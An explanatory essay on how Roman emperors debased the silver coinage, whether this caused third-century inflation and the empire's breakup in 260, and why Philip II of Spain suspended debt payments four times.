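Emperors had no large credit market. In *Debasement and the decline of Rome*, Butcher recounts the historian A. H. M. Jones's argument that the Roman state did not borrow to cover its deficits, so it had to choose between higher taxes and coins with less silver. Roman bankers mostly made small loans to merchants and landowners. The people who could finance a war were mainly rich senators and landowners, who had little reason to trust an emperor with their money. No court could make him repay, he could confiscate their estates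 if he was desperate, and his successor might not honour the debt.

In AD 70, after a year of civil war, the Senate considered a public loan. According to the historian Tacitus, it planned to raise 60 million sesterces from private citizens but soon dropped the idea. That sum, equal to 15 million denarii, would have covered less than a quarter of a year's pay for 300,000 men at the rates of the time.

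Emperors sometimes raised taxes. Caracalla doubled the inheritance tax to 10 percent, and Dio thought he gave citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire so that more of them would have to pay it. But tax rises angered the landowners who governed the cities and filled the Senate. Earlier conquests had also brought in plunder, whereas most third-century wars were defensive or civil and, as Katsari points out, brought no profit.

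### How debasement pays

An emperor who paid 400,000 men 300 denarii each a year, entirely in new coins, would need 120 million coins a year. If each contained 2.7 grams of silver, about as much as a denarius of the early second century, the mint would use 324 tonnes. If he halved the silver in each coin, he could pay every soldier the same 300 coins with 162 tonnes, or use all 324 tonnes to strike 240 million coins and double everyone's pay. The extra copper would cost very little in comparison.

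The gain shrinks once taxes come back in the new coin. Suppose that taxpayers owe 120 million coins a year and that the mint melts down everything they hand over. In the first year they pay in old coins, from which the mint strikes 240 million new ones. After that they have some of each, and anyone with a choice will keep the old coins and pay with the new. If p is the share of taxes that arrives in new coins, the number the mint can strike from a year's receipts is:

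120 million × (2 − p)

The mint can strike 180 million coins when half the taxes arrive in new coins, but only 120 million when all of them do, which is as many as the emperor had before the debasement. Those coins will buy less if sellers have raised their prices in the meantime. The emperor has to debase the coinage again to make another gain.

A real emperor would gain less than this in any one year, because the treasury also paid out old coins without melting them. But the mint did turn old denarii into new ones. Howgego, Butcher and colleagues report in *Coinage and the Roman Economy in the Antonine Period* that it seems to have begun doing so under Nero, having previously obtained its silver more directly from mines. Denarii from before Nero's debasement had disappeared from hoards by the second century, which suggests that the government had withdrawn them.

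### Measuring the silver

Until recently, most accounts of Roman debasement relied on analyses of 5,451 coins that David Walker published between 1976 and 1978. Walker used X-ray fluorescence, in which X-rays are directed at a coin and its metals are identified by the energies of the X-rays they emit. The method leaves the coin intact but detects only the metal near the surface, where Roman coins often contain more silver than they do inside.

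The mint was partly responsible for the difference in silver content between a coin's surface and its core. A mint can heat the blank until the copper near the outside oxidises, then dissolve the oxide in a mild acid, leaving a bright skin of nearly pure silver. Centuries in the ground increase the difference, because copper corrodes more readily than silver. Haklai-Rotenberg (2011), in *Aurelian’s Monetary Reform*, thinks the enriched surfaces probably deceived most ancient users and many modern scholars.

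Kevin Butcher, a specialist in Roman coinage, and Matthew Ponting, an archaeological scientist, avoided the problem by drilling into the middle of each coin. They heated the samples until each element gave off light at its own wavelengths, then measured how much of each was present. *The Denarius in the First Century* counts traces of gold, lead and bismuth together with the silver, because Roman refiners could not completely remove them. A "pure" denarius is therefore one to which the mint deliberately added no other metal.

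The new method changed the best-known figure in the series, the silver content of Nero's debased denarius. Walker had put it at about 93 percent, but the drilled samples contained about 80 percent. The archive *Analysis of Roman Silver coins, Augustus to the reform of Trajan* makes the raw readings available for others to check. But museums are reluctant to let anyone drill their coins, so some results depend on very few specimens. For example, Butcher and Ponting had only seven coins from one of Vespasian's mints at Ephesus, and the silver content of those coins varied widely.

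### From Nero to Gallienus

The table shows the silver content of the main coins struck at Rome, rounded to the standards the mint seems to have aimed at.

| Date | Coin | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Before 64 | Denarius, Augustus to early Nero | Nearly pure |
| 64 | Denarius, Nero | About 80% |
| About 68 | Denarius, Nero's last large issue | About 90% |
| 69 | Denarius, Otho's last issue | About 80% |
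| 82 | Denarius, Domitian | Nearly pure |
| 85–86 | Denarius, Domitian | About 90% |
| 100 | Denarius, Trajan | About 80% |
| 155 | Denarius, Antoninus Pius | About 70% |
| 180 | Denarius, Commodus | About 67% |
| 190s | Denarius, Septimius Severus | About 50% |
| About 250 | Antoninianus, Trajan Decius | About 40% |
| Late 260s | Antoninianus, Gallienus and Claudius II | Under 5% |

The drilled samples show that emperors restored much of the silver twice in the first 20 years after Nero's debasement. Older graphs omit these recoveries and show a smooth decline from Augustus onwards. Trajan's debasement in 100 only returned the coin to the standard Nero set in 64, though it was long regarded as a new low. Reducing the silver from 90 to 80 percent let Trajan make nine new coins from the silver in eight old ones.

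Emperors could also save silver by making the coins smaller. Howgego and colleagues put the denarius at 3.4 grams until 180, 3.2 grams until 187, and 2.8 grams afterwards. Multiplying weight by fineness gives about 2.7 grams of silver per coin before 155 and about 1.9 grams after 187, a fall of nearly a third. The lower weight accounts for slightly more of this fall than the lower fineness, so a graph of fineness alone shows only about half of the debasement in those years. Users could notice a lower weight much more easily than a lower fineness.

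In 215 Caracalla introduced the antoninianus, which weighed about one and a half times as much as a denarius. Most historians believe it was worth two denarii, which would have let the treasury make about a third more money from the same silver. But no ancient text gives the coin's value, and earlier scholars also proposed one and a quarter or one and a half denarii. At one and a half, the treasury would have gained nothing.

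The arguments that the antoninianus was worth two denarii are weaker than the consensus suggests. The emperor wears a radiate (spiked) crown on it, as he does on a bronze coin worth double the next one down, but that bronze coin also contained a more valuable metal, so the crown may not have been a sign of double value. Jones argued that the antoninianus would have been pointless if it were not a debasement, which assumes what he needed to show. Butcher traces much of the confidence in the double value to Germany's hyperinflation of 1923, after which scholars readily saw Caracalla's coin as the start of a similar disaster. The mint also stopped striking the antoninianus in 219 and resumed only in 238, when Balbinus and Pupienus needed money for a war against Maximinus.

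The later fall in fineness does not depend on this argument. The antoninianus replaced the denarius as the main silver coin in the 240s, and its silver content fell from about 40 percent under Trajan Decius to a few percent within twenty years. Most readings from this period still come from the coins' surfaces, so the true figures for the 240s and 250s may be lower than those in the table. There is little doubt about the last issues of Gallienus, however, because tests that destroyed part of the coin also found only 2 to 3 percent silver.

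### Did emperors debase to pay the army?

Walker and many other historians matched the debasements to wars and donatives and argued that emperors lowered the silver whenever they ran short of money. The new dates and measurements contradict part of this account. Otho had already debased the denarius before Vespasian, who was supposed to have done it to pay for the civil war of 69. Walker also found debasements at the start of certain reigns, when new emperors gave donatives. Butcher and Ponting, in *The Metallurgy of Roman Silver Coinage*, call the most important of these "phantoms" that never took place.

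The reign of Marcus Aurelius is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Between 161 and 180 he fought the Parthians in the east and Germanic peoples on the Danube, while a plague probably reduced the number of taxpayers. Yet the denarius kept the weight and fineness it had had since a debasement in 155. Howgego and colleagues find that earlier debasement surprising because it came in the mostly peaceful reign of Antoninus Pius. Marcus may have used other coins to help meet his expenses. Between 162 and 166 the government issued a large quantity of silver coins for Cappadocia, in what is now Turkey, probably to finance the Parthian war, and such provincial silver usually contained a good deal of copper. He may also have saved money elsewhere, but a major war did not always lead to a debased denarius.

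Other debasements fit the military explanation well. Otho lowered the silver content during his three-month reign, while he was fighting for his throne. Domitian raised soldiers' pay in 84 and reduced the silver a year or two later. Historians used to date Trajan's debasement to 107, after his wars in Dacia (now Romania). Haklai-Rotenberg notes that the corrected date of 100 makes it look like preparation for the first war. This is plausible, but the military explanation is difficult to disprove because it can account for a debasement either before or after a war.

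Severus's debasement is easier to explain. It began around 194, while he was still fighting rival emperors, and the civil war may well have caused it. His pay rise for the army did not, since it is usually dated about three years later. The larger army and higher wages that followed made it difficult to restore the silver. Howgego and colleagues conclude that high spending and debasement are somewhat correlated, though less neatly than Walker believed.

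Butcher and Ponting explain the first century's changes in silver content differently. They suggest that emperors wanted a pure silver coinage and restored it whenever they could. Mints in Gaul and Spain often struck purer coins than Rome did, even during the civil war, whereas a ruler who cared only about profit would have used the cheaper standard everywhere. Domitian's purest coins also suggest that pride mattered. The mint seems to have cut at least one of them from silver sheet or plate, so he may have melted down confiscated treasure to improve the coinage.

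This is good evidence that emperors did not simply issue the worst coin people would accept. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they debased because they were short of money, since a ruler who debased only in an emergency would also restore the silver once the emergency passed, as medieval kings often did. After Severus the restorations largely stopped, as one would expect if the emergencies had become permanent.

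### Scarce silver, exchange rates and the need for coin

Silver may have become harder to obtain in the later second century. Howgego and colleagues report that the great mines at Rio Tinto in Spain collapsed around 160–170, and that invaders threatened the Dacian mines in 167. Foreign trade and payments to peoples beyond the frontier also took precious metal out of the empire. New mines in the Balkans made up for some of the loss, but nobody knows how much. Scarce silver is hard to separate from a shortage of money, because the emperor owned many of the largest mines and lost revenue as well as metal for his coins when one failed.

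Elio Lo Cascio has argued that emperors changed the silver content to protect the official exchange rate of 25 denarii to the aureus, the standard gold coin. Suppose an aureus contains 7.2 grams of gold and 25 denarii contain 67.5 grams of silver. The two amounts of metal are worth the same if a gram of gold trades for about 9.4 grams of silver. If silver rises in value and a gram of gold buys only 8 grams, the silver in 25 denarii is worth more than the gold in an aureus. People can then profit by melting down denarii, and the mint can stop them by reducing the silver in each coin from 2.7 grams to 2.3.

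Nobody can test this theory directly because there is no reliable series of bullion prices, and some historians reject it outright. It could explain the small changes of the first and second centuries, including the increases in silver, but hardly those of the third. An antoninianus of 4.75 grams, the weight in 238, would have contained at most 0.24 grams of silver at 5 percent fineness. If it was worth two denarii, silver would have had to become more than twenty times more valuable relative to gold to justify the change. Gold coins also became lighter, which reduces that figure, but probably not by nearly enough for bullion prices to explain the debasement.

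A wish for a uniform coinage explains even less. When coins with different amounts of silver circulate at the same value, people hoard the better ones, so a ruler has a reason to melt them all down and issue a single standard. Trajan may have had this in mind when he recalled old denarii. But Vespasian was apparently content with several standards, since his mint at Rome struck denarii at about 80 percent silver while his mints in the western provinces struck them at 92 to 96 percent. A ruler who wanted a common standard could also have chosen one with more silver.

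Butcher suggests that the third-century economy may have needed more coins. Gold had become scarce in circulation, and people may have been using money for more everyday transactions. Excavations in Greece and Asia Minor support part of this. Katsari found that antoniniani become much more common from the reign of Gordian III (238–244) and generally peak under Gallienus. But soldiers needed more coins too, and coins found at a town site cannot show whether the mint struck them for the army or for trade.

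The steepest debasement came under Gallienus, when Rome was fighting on several frontiers and had lost the taxes of Gaul and much of the East to separate rulers. This timing suggests that the coins were debased to pay the army. Growing demand for small change could have helped people accept the new coins, but it cannot explain why their silver content fell so quickly in those years.

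## Did debasement cause Rome's inflation and its breakup in 260?

By the late 260s the main Roman silver coin was almost entirely copper. Yet surviving prices rose slowly for about a century and did not jump until around 274, by which time the emperor Aurelian had reunited most of the empire. This evidence does not support the view that debasement sent prices soaring, made soldiers' pay worthless, and led provinces to give up on an emperor who could no longer afford to defend them.

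### Why the evidence comes from Egypt

Nearly all the known prices come from Egypt, where the dry climate has preserved tens of thousands of papyri, including receipts, leases, contracts of sale and estate accounts. Harper (2016), in *People, Plagues, and Prices in the Roman World*, collected 441 prices, wages and rents from between AD 1 and 641, of which 407 come from three districts in the middle Nile valley. Very little evidence survives from Alexandria, one of the largest cities in the empire.

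Egypt also had its own currency until 296. The mint at Alexandria struck the tetradrachm, a four-drachma coin, for use only within the province. The government treated it as equal to a denarius, although it contained very little silver. Egyptians were therefore used to a coin worth much more than its metal, and they may have tolerated further debasement more readily than people in Gaul or Italy. No comparable series of prices survives from the other provinces to test this.

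### Wheat and everything else

In the 1990s Dominic Rathbone, a historian of Roman Egypt, showed that wheat prices rose in jumps rather than steadily as the coinage lost silver. They moved little from the later first century until the 160s and roughly doubled between about 160 and 190. They then stayed level for some eighty years before rising tenfold or more around 274. Wine and donkey prices seemed to follow the same pattern.

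Harper's averages show that wheat prices were nearly flat from 166 to 275. An artaba of wheat, about 39 litres, cost 8.1 drachmas before about 165, 17.2 drachmas from 166 to 249, and 16.6 drachmas from 250 to 275. Harper rechecked and reused Rathbone's wheat prices, so these averages are not independent confirmation. The two disagree about the last 25 years, which Harper considers unusually unstable for many goods and services. But his range for wheat in those years, 12 to 24 drachmas, is the same as for the period before. Rathbone's description therefore holds up, at least for wheat, although the range for the last 25 years rests on only 13 prices.

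A reanalysis published in 2021 supports Rathbone on wheat but on little else. It surveyed 18,962 documents and covered four goods (wheat, barley, wine and donkeys) and eight other indicators, such as wages, rents and the prices of houses and slaves. It excluded documents whose dates were uncertain by more than 25 years either way. When a document gave several prices for the same good in the same year, the reanalysis used the median. It fitted a smooth curve to each series, flexible enough to show prices rising after 160 and levelling off after 190.

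Between 190 and 270, only wheat prices levelled off, rising by about 0.1 percent a year, while wine rose by 0.7 percent, barley by 1.4 and donkeys by 1.5. A combined index of the four goods, weighted by the number of observations, rose by 1.1 percent a year. That is slow by modern standards, but over eighty years it multiplies prices by about 2.4 (1.011⁸⁰).

The samples are small, with 40 usable prices for wine after 190, 27 for wheat, 14 for donkeys and 10 for barley, so any single curve is weak evidence. The rise in 11 of the 12 series is more persuasive. Straight lines fitted only to the prices after 190 gave nearly the same rates, so the choice of curve did not create the result. The evidence on land is less clear. Harper found that the average price of an aroura of arable land (about a quarter of a hectare) fell from around 320 drachmas before 165 to 295 afterwards, while the reanalysis,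 which used only land around the town of Oxyrhynchus, shows land prices rising.

Wheat may have been unusual because the government taxed, bought and stored so much of it. State transactions account for 31 of the 71 wheat prices in the reanalysis, but only 4 of the 25 barley prices. In the early third century officials were still paying 8 drachmas an artaba when private buyers typically paid between 10 and 20. Even in private sales, wheat usually cost a multiple of four drachmas, whereas wine sellers bargained over fractions of a drachma. In 246 the governor of Egypt ordered people around Oxyrhynchus to declare all their wheat, which the state could then buy at 24 drachmas. The flat line comes from private sales, but such a large and powerful buyer could hold down private prices too. Wheat is therefore a poor guide to the value of money, and the slow inflation in other goods is probably closer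 to what most people experienced.

### Sixty-seven times less silver

Even this higher estimate of inflation is tiny compared with the loss of silver. Kallmes (2018), in *Imperial Monetary Policy and Social Reaction in Third Century Rome*, puts the silver in one denarius, or in the equivalent share of a larger coin, at 2.7 grams in 160 and 0.04 grams in 274. This is a 67-fold fall. Over the same period the coinage lost 50 to 70 percent of its purchasing power. If L is the share of purchasing power lost, prices have risen by a factor of:

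1 / (1 − L)

A 50 percent loss of purchasing power means prices doubled, and a 70 percent loss means they rose 3.3 times. If prices had risen in inverse proportion to the coins' silver content, an artaba of wheat that cost 8 drachmas in 160 would have cost about 540 by 274, but the average price from 250 to 275 was under 17 drachmas.

A legionary earned 300 denarii a year in 160 and, on the usual reconstructions, between 1,350 and 1,800 after the pay rise of 235. The silver in his pay fell from 810 grams to between 54 and 72 grams by 274. But his pay probably bought more goods, because it rose to 4.5 to 6 times its earlier level while prices rose to only two to three times theirs. If the emperor Maximinus raised pay by half in 235 instead of doubling it, pay still roughly kept up with prices.

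These calculations assume that the army paid its men in full and that prices on the Rhine and the Danube behaved like those in Egypt, and neither assumption is certain. But the calculations are evidence against the claim that worthless coins had turned the army against the emperors by 260, because they suggest that the coins could still buy a lot.

### Why people went on taking the coins

One explanation is that people valued coins more for uses such as paying taxes or buying bread than for their metal. Kallmes argues that the silver coinage had become in some respects a fiat currency, meaning money that people accept because an authority backs it. This was most true of everyday payments. Savers had more reason to care about silver, and hoards show that they preferred older, better coins.

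Haklai-Rotenberg turned the idea into a simple model. Each coin has a metal value m, an official value v, and an exchange value e, which is what sellers will actually give for it. If people trust the coinage completely, e equals v. If they do not trust it at all, e falls to m. Haklai-Rotenberg does not specify what happens in between, but the simplest formula that fits both ends is:

e = m + t × (v − m)

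Here t is trust in the coin, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose a coin with an official value of 100 contains metal worth 50, and the mint cuts that to 5. With complete trust, the coin buys 100 before and after the cut, so prices do not move. If trust then disappears, the coin buys only 5 and prices rise twentyfold. Debasement can therefore seem harmless for decades while increasing the damage a loss of trust would do.

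This explanation is hard to test because historians can measure trust in Roman coins mainly through the prices it is supposed to explain. It also leaves out the number of coins. The mints struck far more of them in the third century, and a larger supply of money normally raises prices even if everyone trusts it. But people may also have used coins for more of their daily business, which would have absorbed some of the extra money. Katsari's finds from Greece and Asia Minor are consistent with this.

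A plague may explain part of the doubling of wheat prices after 160, but probably not all of it. The disease, probably smallpox, struck the empire around 165, and Harper estimates that it killed 10 to 20 percent of the population. With fewer people working, there would have been fewer goods to buy with the same number of coins. But if the money supply and the speed at which people spend it stay the same, a fall in output of a fifth raises prices by only a quarter, and output would have to fall by half for prices to double.

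A second epidemic, the Plague of Cyprian, fits this explanation even less well. Harper thinks it killed perhaps 15 to 25 percent of Egyptians between about 250 and 270, yet the average price of wheat did not rise. Plague may have contributed to the earlier increase, but it was probably not the whole cause. The historian Jean-Michel Carrié attributes the rise in prices in the 180s to monetary causes alone.

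### The bankers of Oxyrhynchus

Some people did refuse the new coins. In late November 260 the strategus of Oxyrhynchus, the official in charge of the district, issued an order that survives as the papyrus P.Oxy. 1411. According to the translation in the Duke Databank of Documentary Papyri's *p.oxy.12.1411*, officials had complained that the owners of the exchange banks had closed them rather than accept "the divine coin of the Emperors". The strategus told them to reopen and to take all coin except what was plainly counterfeit. He extended the order to everyone who did business of any kind, and warned that anyone who disobeyed would face penalties the governor of Egypt had already set.

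The bankers may have worried more about politics than about the coins' silver content. Troops in Syria had proclaimed the emperors, the brothers Macrianus and Quietus, only a few months earlier. Gallienus's forces defeated them in 261, and a banker holding many of their coins might then have had trouble passing them on. Rathbone prefers this explanation because the brothers' coins seem to have been no worse than those already in circulation. Haklai-Rotenberg points out that the strategus mentioned earlier refusals, which suggests a more lasting distrust.

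Both explanations may be partly right, but the papyrus is weak evidence that the public had lost faith in its money. Bankers judged coins for a living, so they would have been among the first to object to bad ones. Other Egyptians evidently kept using the coins, since prices did not rise sharply for another 14 years.

### Aurelian's reform

Aurelian, an army commander, became emperor in 270. In 271 the workers at the mint in Rome revolted under Felicissimus, the official in charge of it. Roman writers accused them of tampering with the coins, presumably to keep some of the silver. The historian Aurelius Victor put the deaths in the main battle at 7,000.

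Early in 274 Aurelian issued a slightly heavier coin that contained almost 5 percent silver instead of 2 or 3. Most of the new coins carried the mark XXI or a version of it, which specialists now usually take to mean twenty parts of copper to one of silver. Aurelian also made the gold coin heavier, with about 50 to the pound instead of 60. Zosimus, a historian writing more than two centuries later, reports that the emperor gave out new silver coins and had people hand over the bad ones, to clear up confusion in business dealings. Haklai-Rotenberg doubts that the government could have organised such an exchange across the empire, and suggests that it was a public gesture in the city of Rome.

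Egyptian prices rose at least tenfold when Aurelian issued better coins, which should have bought more. Haklai-Rotenberg argues that this happened because Aurelian also raised the official value of all coins, old and new. Since Nero's time, emperors had reduced the silver in the coinage without changing the coins' official values, and people had learned to rely on those values staying fixed. Once Aurelian changed them, nobody could be sure that he or his successors would not do it again. People lost trust in the coinage, and prices rose to reflect two centuries of debasement.

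This explanation fits the timing better than general insecurity does. The worst years for Roman government were around 260, when prices were stable, whereas 274 was the empire's most successful year in a long time.

Prices also ended up roughly where the silver alone would have put them, as the model predicts when people no longer trust the coinage. The tenfold leap, on top of the earlier two- to threefold rise, left prices at least 20 to 33 times as high as in 160. A reformed coin weighed about 3.8 grams and contained about 0.19 grams of silver. If it was still worth two denarii, each denarius represented about one twenty-eighth as much silver as in 160.

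However, the check depends on the coin's official value staying at two denarii, and Haklai-Rotenberg argues that it rose. No ancient text gives the new value. The numismatist Sylviane Estiot thinks Aurelian cut the old coins to one denarius and set the new ones at two. Haklai-Rotenberg objects that exchanging old coins for new would then have been pointless for the government.

The reform may also have raised prices more simply, by changing the coins' official value. If an emperor declares that every coin now counts for five times as many denarii, prices in denarii will rise about fivefold even if people trust the coins as much as before. Historians don't know the official values, so they cannot separate this effect from panic. Either way, the reform explains the leap in prices better than debasement alone, because the coins had been at their most debased several years earlier.

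### How the empire split

In 260 the Persian king Shapur I captured the emperor Valerian, who was fighting him in the East and ruled jointly with his son Gallienus. No foreign enemy had taken a Roman emperor alive before. Within months Gallienus had lost control of the eastern and western ends of the empire.

In the west, a commander on the Rhine named Postumus destroyed a band of raiders on their way home and shared their plunder among his men. Gallienus had left his young son Saloninus at Cologne in the care of Silvanus, the praetorian prefect. According to the *Virtual Catalog of Roman Coins*, Silvanus ordered Postumus to surrender the plunder. The soldiers proclaimed Postumus emperor and marched on Cologne, and Saloninus was soon dead. The biography *Postumus* records that Gaul, Britain and Spain had recognised him by 261.

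In the East, Macrianus and Quietus briefly held power, and then Odaenathus, ruler of the Syrian trading city of Palmyra, took over the defence against Persia. Gallienus had little choice but to accept his authority. After Odaenathus died, his widow Zenobia and their son Vaballathus ruled a territory that eventually stretched from Asia Minor to Egypt.

The table sets these events beside the coinage and the price of Egyptian wheat.

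| Date | Control of the provinces | Main silver coin | Wheat in Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 | United under Rome | About 40% silver | 12–24 drachmas an artaba |
| 260–261 | Postumus takes the west; Macrianus and Quietus hold much of the East | Losing silver quickly | No leap |
| Late 260s | Separate rulers in the west and the East | Under 5% silver | No leap |
| 272–273 | Aurelian defeats Palmyra | 2–3% silver | No leap |
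| 274 | Aurelian defeats Tetricus, the last Gallic emperor | Almost 5% after the reform | Rises at least tenfold at about this time |

The coinage was most debased after the provinces had broken away. Some of the steep decline between 250 and the late 260s must have come before 260, but there are too few good measurements from those years to show how debased the coins were when Postumus rebelled. The loss of western taxes then gave Gallienus another reason to debase the coinage.

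### Plunder, defence and a captured emperor

The quarrel over the plunder is the best evidence that money played a part in the western separation. *Gallic Empire* describes the soldiers as angry when Saloninus demanded his share. A government short of cash would have had a strong motive to claim a share that a richer one might have left to the men. But the dispute was about a windfall, and none of these accounts mentions unpaid wages or bad coins. They are based on brief reports by later Roman historians, so the omission does not prove that the troops had been paid in full.

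The need for local defence probably mattered more. An altar found at Augsburg, in the province of Raetia, commemorates a victory in 260 over raiders who were returning from Italy with thousands of captives. Local people fought in the battle alongside the soldiers. According to the commentary in *Augsburg Altar and dedicatory inscription (AE 1993, 1231)*, historians did not know that Raetia had joined Postumus until the altar was found. Someone later chiselled off his name, probably after Gallienus recovered the province. People who had just seen raiders pass through had good reason to prefer an emperor on the Rhine to one far away.

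Postumus acted as though he understood this. Most earlier usurpers had marched on Rome, because an unsuccessful claimant rarely survived for long. Postumus stayed in the north and campaigned across the Rhine in 262 and 263. When Gallienus attacked him in 265, he held his ground.

Valerian's capture explains the timing. It removed one of the two emperors, left the eastern provinces almost undefended, and forced Gallienus to deal with several emergencies at once. Emperors had been debasing the denarius since Nero, and soldiers had been overthrowing emperors over money for almost as long, but no large region had set up its own government for years at a time. There is no sign that a quarrel over pay led to Palmyra's rise. Odaenathus gained power because he could fight the Persians when Gallienus could not.

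A fiscal squeeze may still have made the empire more vulnerable to breakup. With more revenue, Valerian and Gallienus could have kept larger armies on the Rhine and the Euphrates at the same time, and one defeat would have done less damage. This argument is plausible, but it does not depend on the silver in the coins. With the same taxes and a pure silver coinage, the empire would have had fewer coins to pay its troops.

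The west still faced the same costs after it separated. Postumus debased his own coinage in 268, eight years after the break. The following year he put down a rebellion and recaptured Mainz, but his soldiers then killed him. Aurelius Victor says they did so because he refused to let them plunder the city. Four other men held or claimed his title between 269 and 274.

### Reunited on bad coins

Aurelian reunited the empire while its silver coins were among the worst in its history. In his first two years he drove the Vandals from the Danube provinces and other invaders from northern Italy. He then defeated Zenobia in 272 and 273, and Tetricus in 274. For most of this time his mints produced coins with 2 or 3 percent silver. Gold, supplies and the plunder of a rich city like Palmyra may have helped keep his soldiers loyal, but the debased silver coinage clearly did not prevent him from raising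 and moving large armies.

The years after 274 are a better test of whether inflation could break up the empire, because prices had now risen sharply. A soldier's wage, if fixed in coin, would have lost around nine-tenths of its purchasing power. Soldiers kept killing emperors, including Aurelian in 275, but neither Gaul nor the East formed another separate state that lasted as long as the earlier ones. The main breakaway state in this period was in Britain, where a naval commander named Carausius seized power in 286 and his successor held out until 296.

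### Taxes in grain, pay in gold

Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, tried several times to restore the coinage. Between 294 and 296 he introduced a good silver coin and a large copper one with about 4 percent silver. In 301 he doubled the large copper coin's official value from 12.5 to 25 denarii and set legal maximum prices for a long list of goods. If Haklai-Rotenberg is right about Aurelian, Diocletian repeated Aurelian's mistake, because each new official value gave people more reason to expect another change.

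His government had more success in relying less on coins. It collected more of its taxes in kind, taking grain, meat, wine and clothing from the provinces and supplying much of this directly to the army. Payment in kind had its usual drawbacks, but inflation could no longer reduce the value of this part of the revenue between assessment and delivery, since ten artabas of wheat fed the same number of soldiers whatever wheat cost.

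Constantine introduced a reliable gold coin, the solidus, around 312. The mint struck 72 of them from a pound of gold, so each contained about 4.5 grams. The coin spread slowly. Only five known papyri from the first half of the fourth century mention solidi, and all five describe them as something to buy with other money. From the 350s people regularly used them for large payments.

Meanwhile, prices in copper coin rose far more in the fourth century than they had in the third. Harper estimates that the price of wheat in denarii rose about 8,000-fold during this inflation, and the price of silver about 25,000-fold. Most of the increase came in sudden steps, when the government reduced the metal in the coins or gave them a higher official value. An artaba of wheat cost 24 talents (36,000 denarii) in 338 and 846 talents in 357 or 358. Much of that 35-fold rise seems to have happened between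 early 351 and the middle of 353.

Wheat had not become scarce. Its average price in silver fell during the century from about 30 to about 20 grams per hectolitre. People paid in gold or grain could live through the inflation fairly comfortably, but those with savings in copper coins lost nearly everything.

The empire held together through all this. Rival emperors divided the provinces between them more than once, but Constantine reunited them in 324 and his son Constantius II did so again in 353, during or just after the largest jump in prices.

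By then the government had little to lose from the collapse of its small change. An Egyptian tax schedule from the 350s or 370s shows how little of its income still depended on denarii. For one large unit of farmland, the four taxes set in denarii were worth at most 5 solidi in total, while the military tax alone came to a pound of gold, or 72 solidi. The treasury still had to find that gold, along with the grain and clothing, and could not create more of it by adding copper. But it could pay its soldiers in something they wanted. When troops in Gaul proclaimed Constantius's cousin Julian emperor in 360, he promised each man 5 solidi and a pound of silver.

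## Why did Philip II of Spain default four times?

Roman emperors had hardly anyone to borrow from, but Philip II of Spain could borrow more than any earlier ruler. For most of his reign (1556–1598), he owed about five or six years' revenue. Debasing the coinage would have done little to reduce these debts, because his bankers' contracts usually protected them against it. Instead, he suspended payments on his short-term loans in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596, and each time he eventually replaced most or all of them with long-term bonds.

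Historians agree that Philip II borrowed to pay for wars, but disagree about whether he defaulted because he was insolvent, because he was briefly short of cash, or to make his cities accept higher taxes.

### How Castile paid for the empire

Philip ruled Spain, the Low Countries, much of Italy and Spanish America, and from 1580 Portugal. Castile, the largest of his Spanish kingdoms, paid most of his military costs. Around 1560 its treasury took in about 6 million ducats a year. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, in *Debt policy under constraints between Philip II, the Cortes and Genoese bankers* (2012), put this at 210 tonnes of silver, or 42 grams for each of Castile's roughly 5 million people. They cite an estimate of 500 to 1,000 tonnes for the Roman Empire, or 10 to 20 grams for each of its roughly 50 million people. The comparison is rough because a gram of silver did not buy the same amount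 in both periods.

Castile's main tax was the alcabala, a sales tax. From 1536 each city paid the Crown a fixed yearly sum instead and organised the collection itself. The Cortes, an assembly of delegates from eighteen cities, renegotiated these sums only every five to fifteen years. According to *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II* (Drelichman and Voth, 2010), taxes that needed the Cortes's approval brought in 43 percent of Crown revenue between 1555 and 1596. The Crown also took a fifth of the silver that arrived from the Americas. This fifth made up as much as 40 percent of revenue in some years, but in others almost no silver arrived.

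Philip borrowed in two ways. The first was the juro, a long-term bond backed by a particular tax, such as the sales tax of Seville, that usually paid about 7 percent a year. The same local office collected the tax and paid the bondholders, who had first claim on the money. Many of the Castilian elite owned juros, so powerful people in the cities wanted the interest paid on time. Payments were sometimes late or short when the tax brought in too little, but Philip never suspended them.

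An asiento was a short-term loan contract with one or more bankers, most of them from Genoa. In the early 1570s the usual stated interest rate was 12 percent. The bankers could also deliver money abroad, which mattered to a king whose armies fought far from Castile. Drelichman and Voth found in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* that between 1566 and 1600 the bankers delivered 38 percent of the money in Castile, 37 percent in Flanders and 20 percent in Italy.

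The Crown could normally sell juros only against revenue that the Cortes classed as "ordinary", which roughly meant permanent. At 7 percent interest, a million ducats a year of ordinary revenue could support about 14 million ducats of juros. Once interest took all of this revenue, Philip could not convert his asientos into cheaper long-term debt until he found more, and the most reliable kind came from the cities. Negotiations with the Cortes could take years, and in the meantime he kept signing asientos.

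### The four suspensions

Philip inherited 7.5 million ducats of asientos from his father, Charles V. On 17 April 1557, while in London, he suspended payments on them and offered some of the bankers juros at 5 percent. But interest on existing juros already took up nearly all the ordinary revenue, leaving little to back new ones. Philip returned to Castile in 1559 still owing 4.5 million ducats in asientos, and he suspended payments again on 14 November 1560. This time the Cortes agreed to increase the cities' payments by 37 percent from 1562, and the remaining asientos became juros. *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* (Drelichman and Voth, 2013) describes how the Fuggers, a German family who had lent to Charles for decades, took over Crown assets that included the mercury mines at Almadén.

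The third suspension was the largest. Philip was fighting the Ottomans in the Mediterranean and rebels in the Low Countries, and his military spending peaked in 1574. On 1 September 1575 he stopped payments on about 15 million ducats of asientos, roughly two years' revenue. Only about a third was overdue, and the rest was due in later years.

Philip's fourth default came on 29 November 1596, eight years after the failure of the Armada, the fleet he sent to invade England. He was still at war in the Low Countries and feared an English attack on Spain.

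| Suspension | Asientos outstanding | Settlement | Estimated loss to bankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1557 | 7.5 million ducats | Separate deals; some bankers took juros at 5% | Uncertain, perhaps none |
| 1560 | 4.5 million | Juros, after a 37% rise in the cities' payments | Uncertain |
| 1575 | About 15 million | Signed December 1577: juros and former Church lordships; the bankers lent another 5 million | 38% (Drelichman and Voth); at most 11% (Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley) |
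| 1596 | About 7 million | Agreed in 1597: juros | 20% |

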